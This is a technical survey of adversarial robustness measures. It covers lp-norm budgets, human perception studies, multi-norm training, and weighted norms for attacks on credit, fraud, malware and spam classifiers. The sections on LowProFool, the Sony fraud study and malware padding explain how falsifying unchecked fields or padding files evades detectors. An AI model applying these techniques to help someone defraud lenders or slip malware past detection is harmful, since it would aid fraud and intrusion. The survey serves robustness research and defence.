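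There are reasons to be careful with these numbers. Sparsity peaked near p = 1.3, although theory suggests it should peak at p = 1. Eilers and colleagues attribute this mainly to using a different attack algorithm at exactly p = 1. Their method also makes an intermediate answer likely. They rescaled each measure to run from 0 to 1 and picked the p at which the lowest measure was as high as possible. If one curve falls from 1 to 0 while another rises from 0 to 1, that p always lies between the two ends of the range. The study also had no human viewers, so it didn't test whether people would find a perturbation at p = 1.4 harder to see than one at p = 2.

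### What people notice

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-Norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, ran online studies with 299 participants. They altered CIFAR-10 and MNIST images by less than the l0, l2 and l∞ thresholds used in earlier papers. Participants often said that the original and altered images showed different objects or digits. As the one-pixel shift showed, similar-looking images can also be far apart under an lp norm. Closeness under these norms is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike.

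Their participants had to name what was in a thumbnail, which people can often still do long after they notice something wrong with it. Sen and colleagues instead measured when people first notice a change. They recruited 68 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and kept the 42 who passed all four attention checks. Each participant saw a 299 by 299 pixel photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat, and pressed an arrow key to strengthen a change step by step until the picture first looked different from the original. Each photograph had ten kinds of change, including two real attacks.

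Participants noticed changes to the same number of channels at different levels, which lp size can't explain for any p. A change that moves s channels by a levels each has size a · s^(1/p), so if size determined what people notice, two changes with the same s would become noticeable at the same a. When the change affected the red channel of 288 random pixels in the cat picture, the median participant noticed it at 62 levels. When the 288 pixels were around the cat's eyes, the median was 37. For the panda, the median was 57.5 levels when the change affected 288 red channels, but 31 when it affected all three channels of 96 pixels, which is also 288 channels.

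The panda results are also relevant to the 8/255 budget. People noticed the gradient-sign attack at a median l1 size of 1,068,581 levels, or about four levels for each of the picture's 268,203 channels. Another perturbation also changed every channel by an equal amount, but reduced the contrast by raising all the dark values and lowering all the bright ones. People noticed that one at a median of 9.5 levels per channel. An l∞ budget of eight levels is therefore about twice the median at which people noticed the noise, and slightly below the median at which they noticed the loss of contrast.

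No p-norm fitted the data. The 3-norm came closest. Its value varied least among the pictures people found just noticeably different from the original, but it still varied a lot. Earth mover's distance (how far brightness has to move between histograms), structural similarity (a comparison of local patterns), and distance between the pictures' representations inside a neural network did no better. Sen and colleagues used only three photographs. Their participants could always go back to the original, so a person who sees only the altered picture would probably miss more changes.

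### The case for lp norms as a minimum requirement

The usual defence of lp norms is that they set a precise, testable requirement, whether or not they match perception. If people would still recognise a cat after every channel moves by eight levels, a model that labels it a ship has made an error, even though the l∞ ball leaves out many other harmless changes. A computer can quickly check whether a perturbation is within the ball, and one successful attack inside it proves that the model fails on that image. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, adds that norms are convenient to implement and to study mathematically.

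This works only if the ball is small enough that the true label never changes inside it. Goodfellow's slides show how much that depends on p. Excluding 1s, the closest pair of MNIST images from different classes under l1 is a 7 and a 9, at a distance of 19.9. Changing all 784 pixels of a digit by 0.25 leaves it readable to people but has an l1 size of 196. An l1 ball large enough to include that noise would also allow changes that turn 7s into 9s. Under l∞, the noise has size 0.25, which is less than the distance of 0.996 between the 7 and the 9. Goodfellow warns that l0 and l1 do better in other examples.

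The same pair of digits is 3.21 apart under l2. Tramèr and Boneh's l2 budget for MNIST was 2, so the balls around these two images overlap, and no model could classify every point in both correctly. A perfect score therefore shouldn't be the goal of any test with that budget, but such a test is still useful because most digits are further apart.

Sharif and colleagues' result is a more serious problem for the defence, because it suggests that the usual budgets sometimes allow perturbations that change how a person would label the image. A researcher who wants a true minimum requirement should show people a sample of the strongest perturbations, and lower the budget if those people disagree about what the images show.

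### Training against several norms at once

Meeting the requirement under one norm is little evidence of meeting it under another. Tramèr and Boneh prove that for some data no model can do well under both l1 and l∞. To illustrate their argument, suppose the label is +1 or −1, and one strong feature equals the label most of the time. Another 10,000 weak features each average 0.03 times the label, with a standard deviation of 1. A single weak feature barely helps predict the label, but the sum of all of them averages 300 times the label with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign matches the label about 99.9% of the time.

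An l∞ attack with a budget of 0.06 can shift the mean of every weak feature from +0.03 to −0.03, but it barely changes the strong feature. An l1 attack with a budget of 2 can flip the strong feature from −1 to +1, but it barely changes a sum of 300. An input whose strong feature is +1 and whose weak features average −0.03 could therefore be a +1 example after the l∞ attack or a −1 example after the l1 attack. The two look the same, so any model gets one of them wrong. Its error averaged over the two attacks is at least a half, which is no better than always predicting +1.

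Real images are less extreme. Tramèr and Boneh trained networks on CIFAR-10 against l∞ at 4/255, against l1 at 2000/255, or against whichever of the two attacks did more damage to each image. The table gives the percentage of test images classified correctly. The last column, union accuracy, counts only images classified correctly under both attacks.

| Trained against | No attack | l∞ | l1 | Union |
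|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 95.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| l∞ | 92.0 | 71.0 | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| l1 | 90.8 | 53.4 | 66.2 | 53.1 |
| The stronger attack on each image | 91.2 | 65.7 | 62.5 | 61.1 |

Without a trade-off, the last network could have reached 66.2%, the lower of the two specialists' scores, but it fell about five points short. The loss was much greater on MNIST, with l2 included. Specialists scored 91.1% under l∞, 78.5% under l1 and 71.8% under l2, but the best combined network had a union accuracy of only 52.4%. This was partly because the networks learned to ignore any change in ink below the l∞ budget. Ignoring these changes defeats l∞ attacks but also flattens the loss, so the l1 and l2 attacks used in training had no slope to follow and failed to find changes that still fooled the network.

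Jiang and Singh identify l1 and l∞ as the pair that conflicts most under the budgets 12, 0.5 and 8/255. They choose the pair by comparing the volumes of the balls, which isn't convincing, because in 3,072 dimensions the standard formulas give the l2 ball a larger volume than the l1 ball. The dual norms from the loan example provide a better reason. For a linear model with weights w, the three attacks can move the score by at most

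- l1: 12 · max|wᵢ|
- l2: 0.5 · √(Σwᵢ²)
- l∞: (8/255) · Σ|wᵢ|

For a linear model with weights wᵢ, Σwᵢ² is never more than max|wᵢ| times Σ|wᵢ|, so an l2 attack with a budget of at most √(12 × 8/255), or about 0.61, can't change the output more than the stronger of the l1 and l∞ attacks. A linear model that withstands l1 attacks at 12 and l∞ attacks at 8/255 therefore also withstands l2 attacks at 0.5. Neural networks aren't linear, so for them this is only a guide.

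Recent results still show the trade-off. *Robust CurveMoE* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) builds a network with several specialised parts, called experts, and a router that picks one for each input. Its results are in the CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100 rows below, and each of these datasets has 100 classes. The CIFAR-10 rows are from Jin and colleagues, who add a penalty on correlated weights to Jiang and Singh's training method.

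| Dataset | Budgets (l1 / l2 / l∞) | No attack | l1 | l2 | l∞ | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12 / 0.5 / 2/255 | 87.1 | 59.9 | 65.3 | 73.6 | 59.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 12 / 1.5 / 8/255 | 74.9 | 52.6 | 37.6 | 43.4 | 37.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 12 / 0.5 / 8/255 | 58.3 | 28.4 | 36.5 | 19.7 | 18.2 |
| ImageNet-100 | 75 / 2.0 / 4/255 | 73.6 | 67.6 | 54.3 | 42.0 | 39.7 |

In every row, union accuracy is close to the accuracy under the hardest single norm, so most images that survive the hardest attack also survive the others. The hardest norm depends on the budgets. On CIFAR-10, l1 is hardest in the first row and l2 is hardest in the second, where the l2 budget is three times as large.

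Changing the budgets also affects accuracy more than recent improvements in training do. Jin and colleagues' penalty raised union accuracy by 0.8 points at the smaller budgets and 0.4 at the larger ones, but switching from the smaller to the larger budgets lowered it by more than 22 points. Zhang and Wang improved on the best earlier method they tested by 2.4 points on CIFAR-100 and 2.1 on ImageNet-100.

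Training for all three norms still lowers accuracy under each one, compared with training for that norm alone. Jin and colleagues report that a ResNet-18, a common mid-sized network, with ordinary l∞ training scores 82.4% on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 47.1% under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, at 8/255. The same type of network trained for all three norms scores 74.9% and 43.4%. Larger networks do better overall. Jiang and Singh reached a union accuracy of 53.3% on CIFAR-10 by starting from networks already robust to one norm, compared with 44.6% for a ResNet-18 trained from scratch.

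Some papers define "union" differently. *Generalist++* (2025) uses it for the average of the accuracies under l∞ and l2, which can hide a complete failure under one of them. By that measure, Tramèr and Boneh's l∞ specialist would score 43.7% on CIFAR-10, although it classifies only 16.4% of images correctly under both attacks.

Most published robust models are specialists of this kind. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten models from RobustBench and found that their accuracy was an average of 23.5 points lower in the worst case across norms than under l∞. Models trained against l∞ were consistently weakest against l1. Retraining such a model on another type of attack can make it more vulnerable to that attack. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) fine-tuned an l∞-robust CIFAR-10 network for three epochs on each type of attack, and this happened with pixel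 attacks.

Union accuracy can also overstate robustness, because an attacker may combine norms. Tramèr and Boneh blended l∞ and l1 changes in one image, scaling down each budget to make room for the other, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 61.1% to 58.0%. Blending l∞ noise with small rotations and shifts lowered accuracy more, from 65.7% to 56.0%. Tran and colleagues applied different norms to different pixels. One ImageNet model kept 47.0% accuracy under the strongest single-norm attack they tried and 39.4% under the mixture, but the mixture gives each group of pixels its own budget, so the result can fall outside all three norm balls. In Zhang and Wang's network, an l∞ attack that steered inputs towards the expert for l1 cut CIFAR-100 accuracy to 14.6%. This is below the reported union accuracy of 18.2%, which suggests that the standard attacks had missed some of the network's weaknesses.

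### Applying the budget after standardising the pixels

Even with one shared unit, it is possible to get the scaling wrong. Image networks usually receive standardised pixels. On the scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation for CIFAR-10 is about 0.25, so each brightness x becomes

z = (x − mean) / 0.25

A change of 8/255 in z is a change of 0.25 × 8/255 = 2/255 in x. A researcher who runs an attack directly on z with ε = 8/255 therefore tests the model at a quarter of the intended budget. The correct budget in z is (8/255) / 0.25 = 32/255. The same mistake reduces an l2 budget of 0.5 to 0.125 and an l1 budget of 12 to 3, but it doesn't affect an l0 budget.

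The error makes a model look much more robust than it is. For scale, Jin and colleagues' three-norm networks scored 73.6% under l∞ when trained and tested at 2/255, and 43.4% at 8/255. These are two different networks, but a gap of about that size could easily be mistaken for a breakthrough. If the error also occurs during training, the network learns to withstand a change of two levels, and a correct test by someone else will expose the error.

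Many pipelines also use a separate standard deviation for each colour. If red had 0.20 and blue had 0.30, a budget of 8/255 in z would allow a change of 1.6 levels in red and 2.4 in blue, so the l∞ norm would unintentionally become a weighted norm.

Clipping can go wrong in the same way. Attacks normally clip pixel values to the range from 0 to 1 to keep the image valid. With a mean of 0.5, valid values of z run from −2 to 2. Clipping z to the same 0 to 1 range would force every pixel of the original image to between 0.5 and 0.75, washing out the picture and changing it by far more than any of the usual budgets allow.

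The simplest remedy is to make standardisation the first layer of the model, so that the attack and its budget both use pixel values from 0 to 1. Shirian and colleagues define and measure all their limits on that scale. You can check someone else's code by converting an altered image back to levels from 0 to 255 and subtracting the original. Under an l∞ budget of 8/255, a strong attack should change many channels by exactly eight levels. If the largest difference is two, the budget was applied to the standardised pixels.

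## Credit applications: weighting features by what an examiner checks

In the study by Sen and colleagues, people noticed changes around a cat's eyes sooner than changes scattered over the picture. Bank staff also check some parts of a loan application more closely than others. Ballet and colleagues account for this in LowProFool, an attack on models used for credit decisions, which treats a false salary as a larger perturbation than a false number of pets, even if both changes are the same size after scaling.

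### How LowProFool measures a change

Each feature gets a weight vᵢ for how closely an examiner is likely to look at it. The size of a perturbation is then a weighted norm:

‖v ⊙ δ‖p = (|v₁δ₁|^p + … + |vₙδₙ|^p)^(1/p)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two lists feature by feature. The attack looks for the perturbation that minimises

L(x + δ, t) + λ‖v ⊙ δ‖p

where t is the answer the applicant wants, so the loss L falls as the model gets closer to approving the loan. The number λ sets the price of a noticeable change. At zero, the attack ignores the examiner, and if λ is very large, it barely changes the application and the model still rejects it.

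LowProFool reduces this sum in small steps. It clips each feature to the range observed in the dataset, so an applicant can't claim a negative income. Of the altered applications that fool the model, it keeps the one whose changes have the smallest weighted size.

Ideally, examiners would supply the weights, but Ballet and colleagues use the absolute Pearson correlation between each feature and the loan outcome, which is 1 for a perfect linear relationship and 0 for no linear relationship. (Erdemir and colleagues use the opposite weighting to train malware and spam detectors.) Ballet and colleagues also divide all the weights by a common factor. The paper's text and formula give different factors, but the choice only changes the effect of λ, not the features' relative weights.

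To see what the weights do, suppose the bank in the loan example replaces age with years at the current address, which nobody checks, and keeps all the numbers the same. The applicant still needs another 0.4 points, and one standard deviation is still $30,000 or 12 years. Suppose also that income has a correlation of 0.4 with repayment and years at the address a correlation of 0.1. These are the smallest attacks under l2, with and without the importance weights:

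| Attack minimises | Change to the application | Plain l2 size | Weighted l2 size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain l2 | $8,000 and 1.6 years | 0.30 | 0.107 |
| Weighted l2 | $2,000 and 6.4 years | 0.54 | 0.060 |

The weighted attack changes each feature in proportion to its effect on the score divided by the square of its importance weight. That gives 1.2 / 0.4² = 7.5 for income and 0.6 / 0.1² = 60 for the address, so most of the falsification shifts to the address, which nobody checks.

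### Each attack wins by its own measure

Ballet and colleagues tested LowProFool on four credit datasets, including German Credit and Australian Credit. The attack changed the model's answer for about 95% of applications on most of the datasets and 86% on one. Its perturbations were on average 1.7 times as large as DeepFool's in the unweighted l2 norm, but smaller in the weighted norm.

The same reversal appears in the table above, by a factor of 1.8 in each direction. It has to happen if both attacks find the true minimum, because each attack minimises the measure it does better on. The result therefore shows that LowProFool's search works, but it doesn't show that an examiner would miss the changes, since no examiners took part in the experiment.

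*Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* compared LowProFool with DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack, using measures that don't weight features by importance. On two medical datasets, LowProFool fooled the models about as often as DeepFool did, but it was the most perceptible of the three by those measures. We'd expect this because LowProFool allows large changes to features with low importance weights.

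### The distance to the nearest real applicant

A weighted size of 0.06 is hard for a bank to interpret, so Ballet and colleagues compared each perturbation with the weighted distance from the original applicant to the nearest other applicant in the data. If the perturbation is smaller, the altered application is closer to the original than any other real application is. Any common factor in the weights cancels out, so this comparison also works across datasets. The perturbations were generally small, except on Australian Credit, where the weighted change was about four times the distance to the nearest applicant.

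However, the check uses the same weights as the attack, so it can't show whether the weights are wrong. Suppose the nearest real applicant in our example earns $6,000 more and has lived at their address three years longer. That person is 0.084 away in the weighted norm and 0.32 away in plain l2. Each attack, weighted or plain, passes the check in the norm it used and fails in the other.

The check also gets harder to pass as the bank collects more applications, because the nearest applicant tends to be closer. A lie that counts as small in a dataset of 1,000 people might not count as small in one of 100,000.

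An examiner usually sees only the altered application, not the original, so how closely it resembles a real application may matter more than how far it is from the original. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025), a review of 53 studies, reports that Pandey and colleagues measured this resemblance by the distance from the altered record to its nearest neighbour in the training data. Of the 53 studies, 34 used an lp norm as an attack objective, but only 11 considered whether altered records would look plausible.

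### Separating what people check from what the model uses

*Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* describes how a team at Sony adapted attacks to fraud detection, where human operators often review risky transactions. The l2 norm, which allows a few large changes, and the l∞ norm, which favours many small ones, were unsuitable because both treat a field that operators always check the same as one they never look at.

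The team's custom norm uses two numbers for each feature. One is h, which is 1 if operators check the feature and 0 if they don't. The other is v, which here means the feature's importance to the model. Before taking an ordinary norm such as l2, they multiply each feature's change by

αh + β[(1 − h)(1 − v) + hv]

where α and β are numbers between 0 and 1 that set the influence of checking and importance. For a checked feature, the multiplier comes to α + βv. For an unchecked one, it is β(1 − v). With α = β = 1, two levels of importance give these multipliers:

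| | Unimportant to the model (v = 0.1) | Important to the model (v = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Checked by operators | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| Not checked | 0.9 | 0.1 |

A fraudster's best target is a feature that strongly influences the model but that the examiner doesn't check, because changing it carries little risk of detection. LowProFool would miss this feature if it also predicts the outcome well, because the method gives each feature a single weight that heavily penalizes changes to good predictors.

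But the custom norm is better for guiding an attack than for measuring how noticeable it is. A change to an unchecked, unimportant feature counts almost as much as a change to a checked one, though no operator would see it. With α at 0.1 instead of 1, it would count for 0.9 compared with 0.2.

The team's published results use the German Credit dataset, with rejected applications standing in for fraud. They assumed that investigators check 10 of the 20 fields, including the loan's purpose and amount. They then attacked the 82 risky applications in the test set that their model had correctly flagged.

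All three attacks need only the model's outputs. Boundary and HopSkipJump find an altered record that the model accepts and bring it closer to the original, while ZOO estimates the model's gradient. In the standard software, the attacks stopped once the estimated risk fell below 0.5, but the model rejected anyone above 0.192, so none of them succeeded. With the threshold set to 0.192, all three succeeded every time. The table shows the total number of changes to checked fields. In the last column, the attacks also couldn't change age, credit history, guarantors, or personal status and sex.

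| Attack | Ordinary norm | Custom norm | Custom norm, four fields locked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | 592 | 214 | 228 |
| HopSkipJump | 554 | 465 | 418 |
| ZOO | 159 | 133 | 153 |

With the custom norm, Boundary changed an average of fewer than three checked fields per application, down from about seven. But ZOO changed even fewer with an ordinary l2 norm, so the choice of attack mattered at least as much as the norm. Locking the four fields also removed most of ZOO's improvement.

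Changing few features doesn't guarantee that a lie is hard to spot. In one successful attack, ZOO changed only the status of the applicant's checking account, from a balance under 200 Deutsche Marks to no account, which lowered the risk score from 0.275 to 0.127. The Sony team considers such attacks highly imperceptible, but a bank that held the account would know the answer was false.

They also sent 44 altered transactions to a different fraud detection system that was already in commercial use. It accepted six automatically, so no human operator reviewed them. The study therefore shows that the attacks can get past a real model, but it does not show that the custom norm helps them deceive a human operator.

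### Which objections a better scale would meet

Mathov and colleagues object that LowProFool's l2 results are misleading because features can have very different scales. Importance weights based on correlations don't fix this, since a correlation is the same whether income is in dollars or thousands of dollars. With the weights from our example and income in dollars, a $1,000 raise has a weighted size of 400, while ten more years at an address have a weighted size of 1.

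Dividing each change by the feature's standard deviation or range before weighting it would meet this objection, because the importance weights would then represent only the examiner's attention. Ballet and colleagues don't say how they scaled their features, so their 1.7 ratio is hard to interpret. Mathov and colleagues rescaled or standardised their data, but still preferred to count changed features.

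They also consider correlation a poor substitute for expert knowledge, and no choice of scale can fix that. For example, in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026) examined features in data from Lending Club, an American company that matched borrowers with individual lenders. Of those features, the interest rate had the strongest correlation with repayment, so LowProFool would give it the highest weight among them. But Lending Club set the rate itself, so applicants couldn't lie about it and examiners had no reason to check it.

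Correlation can also miss a feature that matters. If the youngest and oldest applicants both default more often than everyone else, age may have almost no correlation with default, and LowProFool would score a false age as barely noticeable.

A bank's records of what its staff verify would be a better source of weights. Lending Club's data has a field showing whether the borrower's income was verified, so an attack could weight income differently for each loan.

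Mathov and colleagues also object that LowProFool treats categories as continuous numbers and drops unordered ones. In German Credit, 13 of the 20 features are categorical. A better scale would help here only after someone had restored the missing categories and decided how much to count a change from one category to another. The attack would also need to produce valid categories. The Sony team did this with one-hot encoding, setting the largest value in each group to 1 and the others to 0.

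Leaving out categorical features can hide much of what an attacker would do. Mathov and colleagues tested their attack on Home Credit, a dataset of loan requests from about 300,000 customers. The attack fooled its target neural network 98.2% of the time and changed an average of 2.27 features, 1.60 of them categorical.

Their preferred measure, the number of changed features, can handle categorical features. But it counts a false salary and a false number of pets equally, which LowProFool was designed to avoid. Adding up the importance weights of the changed features would be a reasonable compromise, if the weights came from examiners.

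### Giving every field the same budget

Niewzwaag and colleagues used about 396,000 Lending Club loans and scaled the continuous features by range. They didn't weight features by how closely an examiner would check them. Their gradient attacks could change four features by up to 0.1 each under l∞: income, debt-to-income ratio, revolving balance (mostly credit card debt) and the share of available credit in use.

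The highest income in the data is $8.7 million, and a tenth of that range is about $870,000, more than 13 times the median income of $64,000. Niewzwaag and colleagues removed implausible values before scaling, so the real allowance may have been much smaller, depending on where they set the cut-offs. The attack could also change income and the debt-to-income ratio independently, although an examiner could recalculate the ratio and notice the mismatch.

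The fixed budget had a strange effect on adversarial training. The table shows the percentage of defaulting loans that a neural network caught:

| Training data | No attack | Gradient-sign attack | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered loans only | 77.3 | 69.8 | 75.1 |
| Includes gradient-sign attacks | 68.4 | 84.7 | 62.9 |
| Includes DeepFool attacks | 78.7 | 76.1 | 78.4 |

After training on gradient-sign attacks, the network caught more defaults under that attack than with no attack. Niewzwaag and colleagues explain that these attacks shift features by a fixed amount, which the network learns to recognise. The attacks pushed defaulting loans towards the "repaid" side and seem to have left good loans unchanged, so the shift became a sign of default.

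DeepFool searches for the smallest change that flips the classification of each loan, so it leaves no such fixed pattern. Against DeepFool, the network trained on gradient-sign attacks caught fewer defaults than the network with no adversarial training, partly because it flagged fewer loans overall. The 84.7% for the gradient-sign network is therefore weak evidence of how it would handle an applicant who lies by some other amount.

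## Malware and spam detection: training with unequal budgets

Equal budgets suit malware even less than they suit loan applications. A malware detector reads thousands of numbers from a program file. An attacker can easily pad the file with extra bytes but can't remove the parts that do the damage. For example, an Android program that misuses a phone's location has to keep its permission to read it.

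Erdemir and colleagues, at Amazon Web Services and Imperial College London, therefore gave features unequal budgets during adversarial training. They trained networks to detect malicious Windows programs, malicious PDF files, risky loan applicants and Twitter spammers, and compared these networks with ones trained under equal budgets.

### Replacing δ with Ωδ

Ordinary l2 training uses perturbations with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε. Erdemir and colleagues use the weighted budget from the loan example, ‖Ωδ‖₂ ≤ ε, where Ω is diagonal and feature i can change by up to ε/Ωᵢᵢ if no other feature changes.

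Erdemir and colleagues give an example with two features in which the classes are closer together along one axis than along the other. An l2 budget of 0.5 suits the axis with the smaller gap but gives less protection than the data would allow along the other. A budget of 0.8 suits the axis with the larger gap, but along the other axis the balls around points from different classes overlap, so the network starts to misclassify unaltered points. Setting the diagonal of Ω to 2 and 1.25, with ε = 1, limits perturbations to 0.5 along the axis with the smaller gap and 0.8 along the axis with the larger one.

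They tried five choices of Ω:

| Choice of Ω | What determines it | Where perturbations have the most room |
|---|---|---|
| Mask | An expert's list of features the attacker can alter | The listed features only |
| Inverse correlation | 1 / \|correlation of the feature with the label\| | Features that predict the label |
| Inverse Shapley value | 1 / \|the feature's Shapley value\| | Features that drive the model's output |
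| Mahalanobis, all data | Covariance of the whole training set | Combinations that vary together across all records |
| Mahalanobis, benign class | Covariance of the harmless records | Combinations that vary together among harmless records |

The mask is a diagonal matrix with ones for the features the attacker can alter and zeros elsewhere. Applying it literally in the constraint would have the opposite of the intended effect, because a feature with zero weight could change without limit. In practice, only the alterable features were perturbed. To achieve the same restriction, a weighted norm would need an infinite weight on every other feature.

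In the LowProFool example, the bank's income field has a correlation of 0.4 with repayment, and years at the current address has a correlation of 0.1. Inverse correlation gives them weights of 2.5 and 10, so income can change by four times as many standard deviations as years at the current address.

A Shapley value, an idea from game theory, measures how much a feature contributes to the model's output. It is the average change in the output from adding the feature, taken over every order in which the features could be added. Unlike correlation, which depends only on the data, Shapley values also depend on the model, so they can detect a feature that matters only in combination with others.

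### A change along a correlation and a change against it

In German Credit, the size of a loan and its duration have a correlation of 0.62, the strongest positive one in the dataset. We can round this to 0.6 and measure both features in standard deviations. The covariance matrix V then has ones on its diagonal and 0.6 in the other two places. Its inverse has 1/0.64 on the diagonal and −0.6/0.64 elsewhere, so the Mahalanobis size of a perturbation is

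√(δᵀ V⁻¹ δ) = √((δ₁² − 1.2 δ₁δ₂ + δ₂²) / 0.64)

| Change in loan size / duration | l2 size | Squared Mahalanobis size | Mahalanobis size |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 / +1 | 1.41 | 0.8 / 0.64 = 1.25 | 1.12 |
| +1 / −1 | 1.41 | 3.2 / 0.64 = 5 | 2.24 |
| +1 / 0 | 1.00 | 1 / 0.64 = 1.56 | 1.25 |

Increasing both the loan size and the loan period follows their correlation, so it counts as half as large a change as increasing the size and shortening the period by the same amounts. Increasing the loan size alone also counts as a larger change than increasing both. With a budget of 1.5, an attack can increase both features by 1.34 standard deviations each, but can move them in opposite directions by only 0.67 each.

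To get this from an ordinary l2 norm, Ω can be any matrix U for which UᵀU = V⁻¹. (The paper sets Ω to Uᵀ, which is safe if U is symmetric but not in general.)

Erdemir and colleagues argue that perturbations with a small Mahalanobis size are more realistic. If the data follow a normal distribution, a perturbation's density falls as its squared size grows, so the first change in the table is e^((5 − 1.25)/2), or about 6.5, times as likely as the second. But this compares the densities of the perturbations alone, which amounts to assuming that the original record x is exactly average. If x was already unusual, the altered record x + δ could still be implausible.

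Across 1,660 adversarial examples from the spam experiment, the average squared Mahalanobis size was 1.28 for training with the benign-class matrix and 2.1 for equal budgets. As with LowProFool, we expect each method to do well on the measure it limits.

An attacker may also have no reason to preserve the correlations between features. Pasting a licence agreement into a malicious program raises the counts of certain bytes without changing the functions it imports, which could break a strong correlation with very little effort. But no attacker can break an arithmetic relationship, such as the one between a Twitter account's follower count, the number of accounts it follows and the ratio of the two. The Mahalanobis distance is larger for changes that break either kind of relationship, but it doesn't rule them out.

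### How Ω enters the training

The training attack is projected gradient descent. If a step takes ‖Ωδ‖₂ above ε, the attack multiplies the whole perturbation by ε/‖Ωδ‖₂. This rescaling gives the nearest allowed point for an l2 ball, but generally not for an ellipsoid. It shrinks the change to every feature by the same factor, so it never shifts the perturbation towards features with larger budgets.

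The loan model shows what this can do. Its weights are 1.2 and 0.6 per standard deviation, so the gradient always points in the same direction and the attack always changes the two features in a ratio of two to one. With inverse-correlation weights of 2.5 and 10 and ε = 1, the attack raises the score by 0.27, but the best perturbation in the same ellipse raises it by 0.48. Dividing each slope by the square of the feature's weight before the step would find that perturbation. (Some attacks on phishing detectors scale their steps by feature range for a similar reason.)

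For a linear model, these diagonal and Mahalanobis choices affect only the length of the perturbation. If we also adjust ε to make the average lengths equal, as Erdemir and colleagues did, they all produce the same training examples. For a neural network, the choices do differ because the gradient varies from point to point, but perhaps by less than their formulas suggest. The mask does change the direction, because it holds some features fixed.

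### Windows programs

The Windows experiment used EMBER, a public dataset with 2,381 features per program, including counts of each byte value, details of the file's sections, and the functions it imports. Of the 800,000 labelled programs, 600,000 were for training. The networks had four layers and took standardised features as input. Only malicious programs were perturbed in training, since attackers don't need to disguise harmless ones. A tenth of the malicious programs were left unaltered to protect ordinary accuracy.

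For the test, Erdemir and colleagues altered real malware using winning methods from a 2019 evasion competition. One method gradually adds bytes until a known model's score drops below a threshold or the file exceeds 5 MB. The others add a new section of size 10,000, filled with a constant value or with text from a harmless file, such as Microsoft's licence agreement. None of them changes what the program does, so these are problem-space attacks.

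The table shows the percentage of altered programs that the networks still detected, averaged over six sets of attacks. Without adversarial training, the figure was 73%.

| Average l2 size in training | Equal budgets | Inverse correlation | Mahalanobis, all data | Mahalanobis, benign class | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 82.7 | 85.3 | 85.0 | 85.4 | 85.3 |
| 1 | 83.3 | 85.7 | 85.4 | 85.9 | 86.7 |
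| 6.7 | 86.3 | 88.2 | 87.7 | 89.0 | 92.0 |
| 11 | 89.3 | 90.0 | 89.9 | 90.9 | 92.9 |
| 18 | 90.2 | 90.5 | 90.5 | 90.7 | 94.8 |
| 25 | 88.4 | 89.7 | 88.6 | 89.0 | 95.8 |

Inverse Shapley values gave almost the same results as inverse correlation.

Erdemir and colleagues point out that the benign-class version came closest to the expert's mask at every size except the largest. It matched the mask at 0.1 but trailed it by 3.0 points at 6.7, more than four points at 18, and 6.8 points at 25. At 18, it beat equal budgets by only half a point.

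With each method at its best size, equal budgets reach 90.2%, the benign-class version 90.9% and the mask 95.8%. So most of the improvement came from knowing which features the attacker could alter. But the mask had an unusual advantage, because Erdemir and colleagues saw that the test attacks affected only three groups of features, two based on byte counts and one describing the file's sections, and allowed perturbations in exactly those groups. A defender wouldn't know this much about future attacks, and the mask could do badly against an attacker who also changed the imported functions.

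They attribute the benign-class version's lead over the all-data version, at most 1.3 points, to perturbations that head towards the benign class. It isn't clear why the perturbations would head that way. The benign-class covariance matrix describes how benign programs vary around their average, but not where that average is. The all-data matrix does include the difference between the classes, which adds variance along the line from one class average to the other, so the same movement along that line measures as a smaller perturbation.

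The averages also don't show some differences between attacks. Padding with zeros fooled the standard network only 35 times in 1,000, and it fooled most of the adversarially trained networks slightly more often. Every network was tested on the same attack files. Erdemir and colleagues had tuned some of these files against three other models, but none against the network under test, so an attacker who could query that network would probably succeed more often.

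### PDF files, loans and Twitter accounts

The PDF dataset has 110,841 samples and 135 features. The test attack, EvadeML, can add, remove and swap objects inside a malicious PDF, so it is less restricted than attacks that only add material. Erdemir and colleagues report that a network with standard training detected 11.1% of the attacked files. Adversarial training raised this to 87.4% with equal budgets and 92.9% with the benign-class Mahalanobis budget, at the budget size that worked best for both. Accuracy on unaltered files fell from 99.5% to 97.6% and 97.8%, respectively. This is some of the better evidence for unequal budgets, because they improved detection over equal budgets without reducing accuracy on unaltered files, and the method used no knowledge of the attack.

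On German Credit, the differences are too small to mean much. The test used 155 applications altered by LowProFool, so each application accounts for about 0.65 percentage points. At an average size of 1, networks trained with equal budgets caught 70.6% and those trained with the best unequal budgets caught 71.3%, a difference of about one application. The largest gap at any size was 2.6 points. The networks also weren't good at the task. With standard training, they reached 69.7% accuracy on unaltered records, and approving everyone would score about 70% if the test set had the same mix of applicants as the full dataset.

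The Twitter data describes 41,354 spammers and legitimate users with 31 features, such as posts per day and the share of followers that an account follows back. The attack changes a spammer's features to lower its spam score, and the l2 size of the change is limited to half the average distance from a spammer to the nearest legitimate user. A classifier with standard training was 94.6% accurate on unaltered accounts but detected only 17.5% of the altered spammers. Each cell in the table gives accuracy on unaltered accounts, followed by the detection rate under attack.

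| Average l2 size in training | Equal budgets | Inverse correlation | Mahalanobis, benign class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.1 / 34.4 | 94.0 / 36.0 | 93.9 / 38.3 |
| 0.3 | 92.6 / 58.3 | 91.8 / 65.0 | 92.0 / 67.9 |
| 0.5 | 91.3 / 82.8 | 91.2 / 87.3 | 91.2 / 86.8 |
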